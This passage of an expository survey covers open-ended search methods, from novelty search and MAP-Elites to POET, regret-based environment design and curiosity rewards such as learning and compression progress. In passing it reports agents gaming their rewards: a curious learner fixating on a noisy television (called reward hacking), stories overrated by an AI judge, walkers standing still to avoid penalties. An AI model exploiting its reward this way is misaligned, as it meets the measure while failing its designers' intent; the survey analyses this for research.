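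The grid filters out much of the trivial variation. Two robots of nearly the same height and mass usually fall into the same cell, so the second survives only if it is faster. The grid also preserves stepping stones that a single ranking would discard. A tall, heavy robot that is the fastest in its cell keeps its place however fast the small ones become, and it may later lead to a better robot.

But a grid has a fixed number of cells. Once they are all full, the program can find better robots of the existing kinds but no new kinds. This is fine for an engineer who wants a good range of designs. For endless discovery, though, it is a limit that plain novelty search doesn't have.

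### Choosing what counts as different

In all of these experiments, a person chose the behaviour description. Lehman and Stanley say that this choice "requires careful consideration", and explain that they used the robot's stopping place because reaching a certain location mattered more than how the robot got there. The novelty score therefore reflects a person's view that location is what counts, even though it contains no information about where the goal is.

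The success of novelty search depends on how each robot's behavior is described. In one test on the hard maze, Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, so two robots in opposite parts of the maze counted as identical if they were equally far from it. The search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, down from 39. In another test, they divided the maze into squares and treated all robots in the same square as identical. With 16 squares, the search took about three times as long, but with finer grids it did about as well as before.

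So the description can be imprecise, but it has to separate behaviours that lead to different places. All the descriptions that worked well were based on position. A description that recorded only how often the robot turned would presumably have produced many robots that just spun.

Lehman and Stanley supplied a judgement about which differences matter, without giving the search the answer. The goal-based search also used the robot's final position, along with the goal's location, yet it did much worse. This judgement is much less than a goal, and it is easy to get right in a small maze. For stories or scientific theories, deciding which differences matter is a large part of deciding what is interesting. In Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, the same decision depends on the observer's loss.

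Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, object that hand-made descriptions limit a search to notions of diversity chosen beforehand. They instead describe each controller automatically by how often it visits each situation and what it does there, then keep the few dimensions along which controllers differ most. An older method, AURORA, trains a neural network to compress sensor data from the robots found so far and measures distance between the compressed versions. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which applies quality-diversity search to sounds, gives another reason to try such methods: writing descriptions by hand requires expertise and may still miss important relationships.

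These methods remove most of the human choice, although someone still decides what the sensors record. However, a large difference may not be important. If the robot's camera faced a television showing static, a network trained to compress its pictures could use much of its capacity to encode the static.

### Learning the measure from people

Other researchers have tried to learn the measure from human judgements. An early attempt was *Innovation Engines*, by Clune and colleagues, which won the best paper award at an evolutionary computing conference in 2015. Programs that evolve pictures usually produce patterns like "trippy desktop wallpapers", as Vice's *How Automating Evolution Could Give Machines Imaginations* put it. Clune and colleagues combined such a program with a neural network trained on real-world data to recognise categories of images. Each category was a cell in MAP-Elites,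 and a new picture replaced the one in a cell if the network scored it as a better match for that category.

The categories replace a hand-written description, but people had invented and labelled them. The network that assigns pictures to these categories is also easy to fool. An evolutionary algorithm can produce pictures that are unrecognisable to people but that such a network places in a familiar category with more than 99 per cent confidence.

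Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, ask people for something simpler than a category. A person sees three artefacts and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. From many such answers, the program learns to place artefacts on a map where similar ones are close together. If the person picks the second, the penalty for the current map is

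max(0, m + D(1, 2) − D(1, 3))

where D is the distance between two artefacts on the map and m is a safety margin. With a margin of 1 and distances of 2 and 2.5, the penalty is 0.5, and the program adjusts the map to reduce it. The penalty reaches zero when the third artefact is at least one unit further from the first than the second is. The learned map then serves as the grid for MAP-Elites. As the search finds better artefacts, the program collects new judgements about them and redraws the map.

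Ding and colleagues first tested this on a robot arm, where the obvious measure of difference is the position of the arm's tip. For everything the search found along the way, the learned measure reached a QD score of 72.5 out of 100, close to the 74.8 of the hand-chosen measure and well above the 53.0 of the best version of AURORA. For the final archive alone, the learned measure scored 56.4, against 74.8 for the hand-chosen one. In a maze, its final archive was no better than AURORA's.

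In the robot tests, a program answered in place of people by calculating which positions were closer together. The results therefore show that comparisons can recover a measure somebody already has, which is useful when people know what they mean by "different" but can't write it down. They don't show that the method captures what people find interestingly different.

A test with an image generator comes closer to showing this. It used no hand-chosen measure, and its comparisons came from a model trained on real human judgements of similarity. When the prompt asked for a bear in a national park, the learned dimensions matched the size of the bear and the type of landscape. In a blind study, people preferred the resulting sets of pictures 58.4 per cent of the time and the image generator's own highest-scoring pictures 31.9 per cent. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023), published the same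 month, also found that a measure learned with human feedback matched what people wanted more closely than one learned from data alone.

### Language models as the measure

A language model can judge differences that are hard to measure in any other way. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, one model writes short stories about a spy and a politician. A second model judges whether each story is good, whether it is closer to romance or horror, and whether it ends happily or tragically. These answers determine the story's quality score and its cell in the grid. Stories already in the grid serve as examples when the first model writes the next one.

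By the judging model's own scores, this method produced a better and more varied collection than any of the simpler methods it was compared with. Human readers saw less of a difference, scoring its collections 0.772 for combined quality and diversity and those from the simplest alternative, which repeatedly prompted the model with the same few examples, 0.767. They rated the individual texts from that simplest method slightly higher. The readers were co-authors and their colleagues, but they didn't know which method had produced which text.

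The model and the readers agreed on a text's category 83 per cent of the time, about as often as two readers agreed with each other (80 per cent). But the model's quality ratings matched human ratings less well among the texts it rated highest, between 0.995 and 1. This was probably because the search had found phrasings that the model overrated, as Goodhart's law would predict.

People still had to choose the dimensions. A search that varies genre won't explore the difference between first-person and third-person narration. When the dimension was whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters dealt with each other, which a human writer would care about.

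The next step is to let a model choose the dimensions too. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), a language model writes the behaviour description for a robot gripper as code. The model picks four moments in the simulation, such as the gripper's first contact with an object, and writes functions that extract information at those moments. Nobody has to specify the measurements for each new task, but the model's choice of moments presumably comes from what people have written about handling objects.

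### Breeding language models

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to language models. Its system, AC/DC, creates new models by merging the weights of existing ones and adding noise. It describes each model by which tasks it can and can't solve, so it needs no grid or predefined kinds of model.

AC/DC scores a model by its mean distance to the k nearest models that perform better than it does. This is the novelty score, except that worse models don't count as neighbours. Suppose there are four tasks. Model A solves the first three, B solves the first two, and C solves only the fourth. Let k = 1, and let distance be the number of tasks on which two models differ. B's nearest better model is A, at a distance of 1, and C's is B, at a distance of 3. C outscores B despite being the weakest of the three,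 because no better model solves the fourth task. A has no better model to compare with, and the system keeps it automatically.

Dai and colleagues measured coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. Eight evolved Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters each covered 9.78 per cent more than a single model with 72 billion, but the group had eight attempts at each question and the larger model had only one. A fairer comparison gives one ordinary small model eight attempts too. Across four model families, the evolved groups beat this baseline by 2.04 per cent on average, or by about 0.4 per cent without the one family that produced most of the gain.

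Turning coverage into a single answer is also hard. The eight evolved models from the older Qwen2 family covered 8.83 per cent more than the large model, but did 2.19 per cent worse when a selection procedure picked one of their answers.

AC/DC also avoids the fixed grid's limit, because it keeps adding tasks, and each new task is a new way for models to differ. A larger language model generates the tasks, starting from a small set that people wrote by hand. Another model compares each proposed task with the three most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't new enough. The system then drops any task that none of its models can solve. The behaviour description therefore consists entirely of tasks that one language model generated and another accepted as new, and nobody chooses it directly.

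## Machines that invent their own problems: POET

A search that can vary only its solutions eventually runs out of new things to find in its environment, as novelty search does in an enclosed maze. This doesn't happen in nature because new organisms create new problems for others, as trees did for giraffes.

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to evolve problems and solvers together. It generates its own curriculum of obstacle courses for simulated walkers.

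### Minimal criterion coevolution

POET's direct ancestor is minimal criterion coevolution, which Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley published in 2017. It keeps a population of mazes and a population of neural networks that try to solve them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. The method needs no archive or behaviour description, yet in a single run the mazes become more complex and the networks continue to solve them.

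Wang and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the method. Once a network has solved a maze, there is no pressure on it to solve the maze better. The method also deletes any new maze that is slightly too hard for every current network, even if one of them could learn it with some practice, so difficulty can rise only by drift.

### How POET works

POET's walker is a simulated body on two jointed legs. A small neural network controls it through motors at the hips and knees. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230.

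A course is a short list of numbers that set the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained agent, and in the main experiment it kept up to 20 courses active, each with its own agent. It repeats these steps, some more often than others:

1. **Mutation.** A course may have offspring once its agent scores 200 on it. The program copies the course and changes some of its numbers at random.
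2. **Minimal criterion.** The program runs a copy of the parent course's agent on each new course, and discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
3. **Novelty ranking.** It ranks the remaining courses by the novelty score from novelty search, comparing their numbers with those of present and past courses.
4. **Admission.** Starting with the most novel course, it looks for the best available agent and checks the criterion again, in case that agent finds the course too easy. When there are too many active courses, the oldest go into an archive.
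5. **Optimisation.** Each agent trains on its own course. The program tests 512 slightly altered copies of the agent's network and shifts the network towards the copies that scored well.
6. **Transfer.** The program tries agents on one another's courses, both as they are and after one training step. If a visitor beats the resident agent, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

Here is an invented example of steps 2 and 3, with four offspring of a course that has moderate gaps.

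| New course | Score of the parent's agent | Novelty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower gaps | 320 | – | Discarded as too easy |
| Stumps as well as gaps | 15 | – | Discarded as too hard |
| Slightly wider gaps | 190 | 0.4 | Ranks second |
| Rough ground as well as gaps | 90 | 0.6 | Ranks first |

POET therefore judges how interesting a course is first by whether it is challenging but solvable, and then by how novel it is. It uses the score range from 50 to 300 to roughly predict whether an agent will learn anything from a course. The range also fixes the second weakness of minimal criterion coevolution, because it lets POET keep a course that no agent has solved yet.

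### What transfer does

Wang and colleagues trace one family of courses. The first agent learned to cross flat ground without fully standing up, a gait that worked but was a local optimum. At iteration 400, the flat course produced a child course with small stumps. A copy of the crouching agent moved there and kept stumbling. Over several hundred iterations, the copy learned to stand up and jump over the stumps.

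At iteration 1,175, POET transferred this upright agent back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching agent. With further training it reached a score of 349. When the researchers turned transfer off and trained the original agent for 3,000 iterations, it kept crouching and reached 309. Training on stumps had therefore led to better walking on flat ground than training on flat ground alone.

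In this family, transfer improved performance on an easy course. A separate experiment gives evidence that transfer makes hard courses solvable. It graded courses by how many of three conditions they met: stumps at least 2.4 units high, gaps at least 6 wide, and roughness of at least 4.5. The corresponding values in the standard benchmark that POET adapts are 2, 3 and 1. Courses that met one condition were "challenging", those that met two were "very challenging", and those that met all three were "extremely challenging". All three ordinary runs of POET solved courses at every level, while three runs without transfer solved no extremely challenging courses.

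Transfers were also common. Each run included about 19,000 attempts to replace an agent, and roughly half succeeded. Many of these replacements were probably flukes, since the incoming agent needed only one lucky score to win. A later version required the incoming agent to beat the best of the current agent's last five scores, both before and after a training step. The success rate fell from 50 to 22 per cent, and POET reached the same difficulty with about 80 per cent of the computation.

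### Direct training and hand-made curricula

Wang and colleagues tested whether POET's elaborate process was necessary or whether ordinary training could solve the same courses. They took five courses that POET had invented and solved, and made five attempts at each, training new agents from scratch with the same optimiser.

| Course | Best score from direct training |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
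| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very large downward steps | 24.0 |
| Gaps, stumps and rough ground | 19.2 |

POET's agents scored above 230 on all five. The directly trained agents typically stopped at the first serious obstacle, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling. This is another example of deception, since the score rewarded a habit that made success impossible.

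A fairer comparison for POET is a curriculum that builds up to the target course. Wang and colleagues started an agent on flat ground and raised the obstacle settings step by step towards those of the target, moving on whenever the agent scored 200. They made five attempts at each of 18 targets. The curriculum often solved the challenging courses but fell well short on the very challenging and extremely challenging ones.

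The comparison somewhat favours POET. Every target was a course that POET had already solved, so the comparison didn't test whether POET could reach a course chosen by someone else. The curriculum got as much training as POET had used along the target's own line of ancestors, but a POET run also trains agents on many other branches, and some of those agents may later transfer into that line. Still, extra training time alone seems unlikely to close such a large gap in scores, especially as the directly trained agents had stopped moving forward.

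### Enhanced POET

The original POET could generate only obstacle courses that its list of numbers could describe. It measured novelty with the same list, so a new kind of obstacle would have needed a new measure. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) changed both how courses were described and how novelty was measured.

The new generator is a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. These networks evolve by NEAT, the method from the maze experiments, so the first courses tend to be flat or sloping. In theory such a network can produce any landscape. But landscapes that varied have no obvious list of features to compare, so the researchers compared courses by how the agents ranked on them.

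The program runs every current and archived agent on a course. It treats all very low scores as equal and all very high scores as equal, then converts the scores to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two courses is the straight-line distance between their lists of ranks. Here is an invented example with three agents.

| Agent | Flat ground | Gentle slope | Stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
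| Fast walker | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Careful walker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walker with one leg raised | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The agents rank in the same order on the slope as on flat ground, so the distance between the two courses is 0, although they look different. On the stumps the order is reversed, because raising a leg wastes energy on flat ground but clears a stump, and the distance from flat ground is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4. The idea is that a course is meaningfully new if it favours different abilities.

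On the original obstacles, this general measure produced courses as varied and difficult as the hand-made measure did, but needed 82 per cent more computation. That increase seems reasonable for a measure that contains no information about stumps or gaps.

Wang and colleagues compared POET with other training methods again, this time on 15 of the new courses, taken from early, middle and late in five runs. They tried two standard learning algorithms, both directly and with a curriculum that gradually raised the ground from flat to full height. These methods could solve early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones, and direct training solved none of the late ones.

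### The curve

Enhanced POET also introduced ANNECS, a count of courses that measures whether a run is still producing anything new. To be counted, a course must be neither too easy nor too hard, when it first appears, for the agents from the run so far, including archived ones. Some agent must also eventually solve it.

The original POET's count rose at first about as fast as Enhanced POET's, then levelled off after around 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count rose almost in a straight line through 60,000 iterations, slowing slightly after 30,000. Both curves are medians of five runs. Because the two systems differ in both algorithm and generator, the curves don't show how much each change contributed. Wang and colleagues attribute the original's stall to its limited stock of obstacles.

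They attribute Enhanced POET's slight slowdown to the time agents need to master harder courses. Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning*, offer another explanation. They think an agent's fixed-size network eventually becomes too small for the courses. When they reran Enhanced POET with 20 active courses instead of 40, its count began to slow after about 13,000 iterations. When they let the networks grow, the best version's count rose steadily. This result is suggestive, but their version also used a different training algorithm, and they had the resources for only two runs of each method.

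Even if the ANNECS curve never flattened, it would not show whether the new courses were worth having. ANNECS counts any course that was a suitable challenge for these agents, whether it introduces a new kind of obstacle or just another awkward arrangement of bumps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could see POET as a meandering, almost random walk. They reply that its agents learned to cross ground like dried lava and to brace for landing after a long fall, which they call "genuinely meaningful" skills. They may well be right, but this is a human judgement about the results that no part of the algorithm makes.

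### Regret as a rival rule

POET's thresholds of 50 and 300 suit one walker and one scoring system. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) object that a person had to choose these limits and that generating courses only to discard them wastes computation. They propose selecting environments by regret, the difference between the best achievable result and the agent's result.

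Nobody knows the best possible result in a newly invented maze, so their system, PAIRED, trains a second agent and uses its result instead:

regret = U(second agent) − U(main agent)

where U is the total reward an agent earns. A third network designs the mazes and tries to make this difference large. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. If the designer walls off the goal, both agents score 0 and the regret is 0. If it leaves the room empty, both soon score 1 and the regret is again 0. The designer gains only from a maze that the second agent can solve and the main agent can't. As the main agent improves, the designer has to find harder mazes.

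If all three networks reach an equilibrium, where none can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the main agent's strategy minimises its largest possible regret. Dennis and colleagues prove that such a strategy succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some strategy can do so and that success and failure are clearly separated. In practice, training may never reach equilibrium. PAIRED also can't distinguish a solvable maze that defeats both agents from an impossible one, because both have an estimated regret of 0.

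Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, combined regret with POET's practice of mutating earlier courses. Their method, ACCEL, trains a single agent on all the courses and has no designer network. It estimates regret from how far the agent's results exceed its own predictions, keeps the courses with the highest estimates, and makes small random edits to them.

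ACCEL produced courses about as difficult as POET's on one graphics processor. It used 2.07 billion steps of simulated experience, less than 0.5 per cent of POET's total. (The paper gives 0.05 per cent in its introduction but 0.5 in its results section, and *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) also gives 0.5.) ACCEL also has no bonus for novelty. This is a serious challenge to POET because POET's novelty score pushes the obstacle settings towards extreme values, and those same settings determine which courses count as "extremely challenging".

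But POET produces specialist agents, which often fail on courses other than their own, even earlier ones, while ACCEL produces a single agent. That agent solved 12 per cent of new, randomly generated extremely challenging courses, compared with 1 or 2 per cent for agents whose training courses were chosen in two other ways. When Parker-Holder and colleagues recreated the settings of six courses that POET had solved, their ACCEL agents rarely succeeded. Their test was harder than POET's because each POET agent had practised on one exact layout, while the ACCEL agents faced a new layout every time.

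Regret measures what an agent still fails to do, which is roughly what it could learn, but it doesn't measure whether the lesson matters. For example, a silverware-arranging robot that generalised badly could have high regret on every new arrangement. Parker-Holder and colleagues expect that larger spaces of environments may need a separate way to encourage diversity.

### What people still choose

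Each method replaces some human decisions and keeps others.

| Method | How it selects problems | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal criterion coevolution | At least one network solves the maze | How to represent mazes, and the criterion |
| POET | Score between 50 and 300, then novelty of the obstacle settings | The kinds of obstacle and their maximum sizes, the thresholds, the walker's body and the reward |
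| Enhanced POET | The same kind of range, then novelty of the agents' ranking | That the problem is an obstacle course, the thresholds, the body and the reward |
| PAIRED | Difference between two agents' results | Which parts of the environment can vary, and the reward |
| ACCEL | Estimated regret | Which parts can vary, how to edit them, the starting courses and the reward |

In all the walking experiments, a person chose to reward moving forward. Wang and colleagues say that a truly open-ended system would eventually have to vary the reward too, but they leave this for future work.

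The other lasting limit is the range of problems the system can create. Enhanced POET can generate terrain of any shape, but it can't add a door, a tool or another walker. Wang and colleagues expect that even this improved system will eventually run out of new courses that the walker can physically cross. They attribute this to the obstacle course and consider the algorithm itself unbounded, but nobody has yet provided an unbounded environment in which to test that.

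It is also unclear how much of the variety people would notice. A slight change in the spacing of some bumps might make one gait fail but not another, which would change how the agents rank. The program would then count the course as a new kind of challenge, even if a person saw only another bumpy track. Enhanced POET mainly illustrates variety with a gallery of 12 courses from one run, which do look different from one another. But the researchers chose them with a procedure that repeatedly adds the course that differs most, by their own measure, from those already chosen. A fairer test would show people courses picked at random.

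Such questions have been hard to study because the experiments take so much computation. One run of the original POET took about 10 days on 256 processor cores, and one run of Enhanced POET took about 12 days on 750 cores, or about 216,000 core-hours. Each run by Nasir and colleagues took between 50,000 and 200,000 core-hours.

### From obstacle courses to language models

Researchers soon applied POET to other problems. Nasir and colleagues list versions that evolve levels for simple video games, walking tasks in three dimensions, and the bodies of robots. Each still works within a format that people designed. Other researchers have tried to escape this limit by having language models write environments as code.

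By 2026, the AC/DC system of Dai and colleagues was also evolving problems and solvers together, with language models as the solvers. AC/DC has a minimal criterion for each. It drops tasks that no model can solve, and it uses a judging model to read samples of each new model's output and reject any model that produces gibberish.

The rule for tasks is closer to minimal criterion coevolution than to POET, because at least one current model must be able to solve each task. The system checks what share of the models solve an existing task and uses the result to decide whether to ask a larger language model for a harder version, an easier one or a new variant, so difficulty doesn't have to rise by drift. The larger model replaces the random mutation used in POET. It also tries to solve its own task and corrects errors in the program that scores the answers.

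## Learning progress and compression progress as measures of interest

POET judges a problem by an agent's score on it, using thresholds that people set. A more general proposal is to compute interest from changes in the learner itself, with no human data. Psychologists use the term intrinsic motivation for the drive to do something for its own sake, and Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, describe how robotics researchers took up the idea from the study of child development. In a program, it becomes an extra reward that the learner calculates for itself:

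total reward = external reward + β × intrinsic reward

The external reward comes from a task, such as points in a game, and β sets the weight of the intrinsic reward. Some experiments use no external reward. Researchers have tried several formulas for the intrinsic reward, and most of them fix a fault in an earlier one.

### Rarity and prediction error

The simplest formula rewards the learner for encountering whatever it has encountered least often. In a small world this works for a while, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that the learner ends up visiting everything equally often, and then learning stops. In a large world it never encounters exactly the same thing twice, so every count is one. The learner then needs a rule for which things are similar enough to count together. Novelty search has the same problem with its behaviour description.

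Prediction-error methods use a model instead of a count. The learner predicts what it will see after each action, and its reward is the size of its mistake. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested this on 54 games and simulations with no external reward. Their best version scored more points than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and in Super Mario Bros. an agent discovered 11 levels. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the agent learned to stay alive because losing its last life reset the wall to a pattern it could already predict, which gave it little reward.

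The weakness of rewarding prediction error is that a noisy television never stops producing it. The screen in the dining room example shows 100 by 100 random dots. If a black dot counts as 1 and a white one as 0, the best possible prediction for each dot is one half, which is always wrong by one half. The squared error is 0.25 per dot, or 2,500 per picture, even after a million pictures. The learner gets no reward for looking at a wall it has already studied. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the television as reward hacking, meaning that the learner collects the reward without doing what its designers wanted to encourage.

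Burda and colleagues tested how a television affects curious agents in a nine-room maze with a goal in the furthest room. Without the television, agents with only the external reward never found the goal, while agents that were also curious typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents did eventually reach the goal consistently. Anything too complicated for the learner's model, such as leaves moving in the wind, can create the same trap without being truly random, because it will also keep producing errors.

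### Rewarding a change in the learner

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first solution to the noisy TV problem was proposed in 1991, soon after the problem appeared. The idea was to reward prediction errors that shrink over time. This rules out the noisy television, because an agent's errors in predicting it are large but never shrink.

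Information gain is one way to make this exact. The learner holds a set of hypotheses with a probability for each, and its reward is how far an observation moves those probabilities:

information gain = Σ p(h after) × log<sub>2</sub> [p(h after) / p(h before)]

with the sum running over the hypotheses h. Suppose a button always turns on either a red light or a green one, and the learner thinks the two equally likely. One press settles the question and gains 1 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.5) = 1 bit. A second press gains nothing. Static gains nothing either, once every hypothesis that the learner still takes seriously predicts it equally badly.

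This is a good answer in theory, but keeping probabilities for every hypothesis about a world of images takes a lot of computation. Learning progress takes less because it requires only measuring how well the learner is doing at two different times.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and their colleagues at Sony's laboratory in Paris developed this idea in robots. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) calls the method Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues) reports that when the method ran on a real robot, the robot's activities grew more complex in a developmental sequence that nobody had programmed. In *Discovering communication* (2006), Oudeyer and Kaplan put a robot among objects, some of which could communicate, to explore whether children might discover communication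 simply by looking for things to learn.

### Measuring progress with two averages

A learner's success rate jumps about from luck, so comparing two single attempts would mostly measure noise. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, instead keep two running averages for each task. The fast average follows recent results, and the slow average follows the fast one:

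learning progress = |fast average − slow average|

In an invented example, the fast average moves halfway towards the latest success rate after each round of practice, and the slow average then moves halfway towards the fast one. Both averages start at 0 for the improving task and at the long-run success rate for each of the other tasks.

| Task | Success in the last two rounds | Fast average | Slow average | Learning progress |
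|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 95%, 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Impossible | 0%, 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Improving | 40%, 80% | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Limited by luck | 20%, 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Being forgotten (was 80%) | 40%, 0% | 30% | 50% | 20 points |

If the improving task stays at 80 per cent, both averages will reach 80 per cent and its learning progress will return to zero.

Learning progress has an advantage over POET's thresholds when luck limits success at a task. Kanitscheider and colleagues worked in the video game Minecraft, where a player can collect jungle planks only if the game starts in a jungle. If a fifth of games start there, even a perfect player succeeds only a fifth of the time. A rule that looks for tasks of middling difficulty may keep choosing this task forever, even when the player can no longer improve. Regret measured against the best recorded result has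 a similar fault, because that result may have been lucky.

Each of the experiment's 107 tasks was to obtain a particular item within five minutes. Many items depend on others. A diamond, for instance, requires tools that the player must make from materials found earlier. The researchers counted an item as learned if the agent could obtain it on request more than 5 per cent of the time.

| Training method | Items learned |
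|---|---|
| Tasks chosen at random | 17 |
| The same, with a bonus for picking up any of the items | 43 |
| The same, with the bonus only for items not yet learned reliably | about 70 |
| That bonus, with tasks chosen by learning progress | 82 |

In the last version, the program devoted about 90 per cent of the practice to roughly a fifth of the tasks, favouring those with high learning progress and low success rates.

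The measure counts losses as well as gains. This matters because an agent rewarded only for improvement learned up to 79 items but kept forgetting many of them. For example, getting better at collecting saplings led it to practise more above ground, which improved other surface skills and led to still more practice there. Meanwhile, it lost its underground skills. With the two-way measure, the agent returns to practising a task when its success rate falls.

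These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Each method had a single run, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, and Kanitscheider and colleagues describe the paper as partial work. The bonuses accounted for most of the improvement, raising the count from 17 items to about 70, and learning progress added the last 12. People also wrote the list of 107 items, for a game that other people had designed to be worth playing.

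### Learning progress against the television

Hou, An and Du (2025) tested learning progress against noise directly in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. Their learner has one network that predicts the next observation and a second that predicts how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the predicted old error minus the actual new error. The second network averages out chance variation, since a single old error could be unusually small and make it look like the learner had got worse when it had improved.

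One of their tests used a simulated car in a valley. They divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the car visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the agent's observations with random numbers.

| Intrinsic reward | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
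| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise made the prediction-error method almost useless but harmed learning progress much less. Without noise, though, four of the six other methods explored more of the valley than learning progress did. Even with noise, learning progress had only a small lead over the disagreement method, given that the experiment had five runs and their results varied a lot.

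Hou and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that their reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the gain. They describe this relationship as monotone, but the theorem gives only a lower bound on the reward, so a larger reward doesn't guarantee that the learner has gained more information.

### Compression progress

Learning progress needs something to make progress on. Somebody has to pick the test, whether it is obtaining a Minecraft item or predicting the next picture, and a narrow test will run out. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, proposes a test that applies to any data at all, which is how briefly the learner can describe everything it has experienced. In Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, the reward is the number of bits that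 learning saves:

compression progress = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Suppose a robot drops stones and records 100 distances at 20 bits each, for a total of 2,000 bits. If it then discovers that the distance grows with the square of the time, it can store the rule, which takes perhaps 100 bits, plus a 3-bit correction per measurement for instrument error. The new description takes 100 + 300 = 400 bits, so the discovery yields 1,600 bits of compression progress. Dropping more stones of the same kind yields almost no further progress.

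The rule's length has to count toward the compressed size, because otherwise the robot could call the whole record a "rule" and claim to have compressed it to nothing. Counting it is how compression progress deals with the endless list of telephone numbers, which met Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. Once a learner has noticed that each list repeats the one before, it can make no more progress, because each new random number takes up as much room in its memory as in the raw data.

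Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting while that description is getting shorter, which makes interest the rate of change of beauty. An agent in a dark room has a very short description of its experience, and an agent watching static has a very long one. Neither can shorten its description, so both are bored. On this account, Newton's law of gravity was a huge discovery because one short formula shortened the description of every falling object. Einstein's theory shortened it further by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions.

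*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) applies the theory to people as well as machines, including artists, dancers and pure mathematicians. The evidence for this is a set of qualitative examples. An obvious difficulty is that people play a favourite song hundreds of times, long after they have learned it. Schmidhuber attributes some such cases to external rewards, such as the memory of a first kiss. That may be true, but the theory is hard to test if awkward cases can be explained away like this. It is more convincing as a design for machines.

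### Predicting progress before it happens

Information gain, learning progress and compression progress all measure what a learner gained from something it has already studied, but an open-ended system can't study everything it invents. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore argue that interest should mean expected future progress. They think this matches what people usually mean when they call something interesting, which is that there seems to be more to discover in it.

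A learner could try to learn this forecast from experience, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber list three difficulties. The correct forecast changes over time, because a topic becomes boring as the learner masters it. Each example for learning the forecast can take a whole round of training to produce, because the learner has to find out how much it learns from a task. And when a network trains on many items at once, it is hard to work out which of them helped. So they ask the more basic question of whether past progress on something predicts future progress on it.

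Herrmann and Schmidhuber begin by adding the new object to the learner's compressed record of everything so far and asking how far the combination will shrink. The object might be noise, which only adds bits. It might contain a pattern of its own, or it might share a pattern with the old record, as a new law of physics can simplify observations made years earlier. They consider this last case the most interesting.

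Next, they plot the length of the shortest description the learner could find against the amount of computation it needs. For the first million digits of π, with very little computation, the only option is a program that contains the digits and prints them. With more computation, a short program can calculate π instead, so the curve starts high and drops suddenly. Other objects have several drops, each a breakthrough that becomes possible with a certain amount of computation. After some computation, a learner has covered the left part of the curve, and the open question is whether there is another drop to the right.

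Their main result concerns the gap since the last drop, which they call the stagnation length. They measure it in bits of model complexity, where the model is the structured part of a description, like the rule about falling stones, as opposed to the corrections. If the last breakthrough needed a model of m bits and the search has now covered models of up to t bits, then

chance of another breakthrough ≈ 2<sup>−(t − m)</sup>

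apart from a correction that depends on the length of the data. Each further bit without progress halves the chance. With m = 40 and t = 50, it has fallen by a factor of about 1,000. The expected amount of future progress falls in the same way.

In Herrmann and Schmidhuber's analysis, the size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter. Other things being equal, a topic that yielded a small insight a moment ago is more promising than one that yielded a huge insight long ago. They note that this conflicts with common practice, since systems like the one for Minecraft prioritize tasks with large recent gains.

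### What kind of world the data comes from

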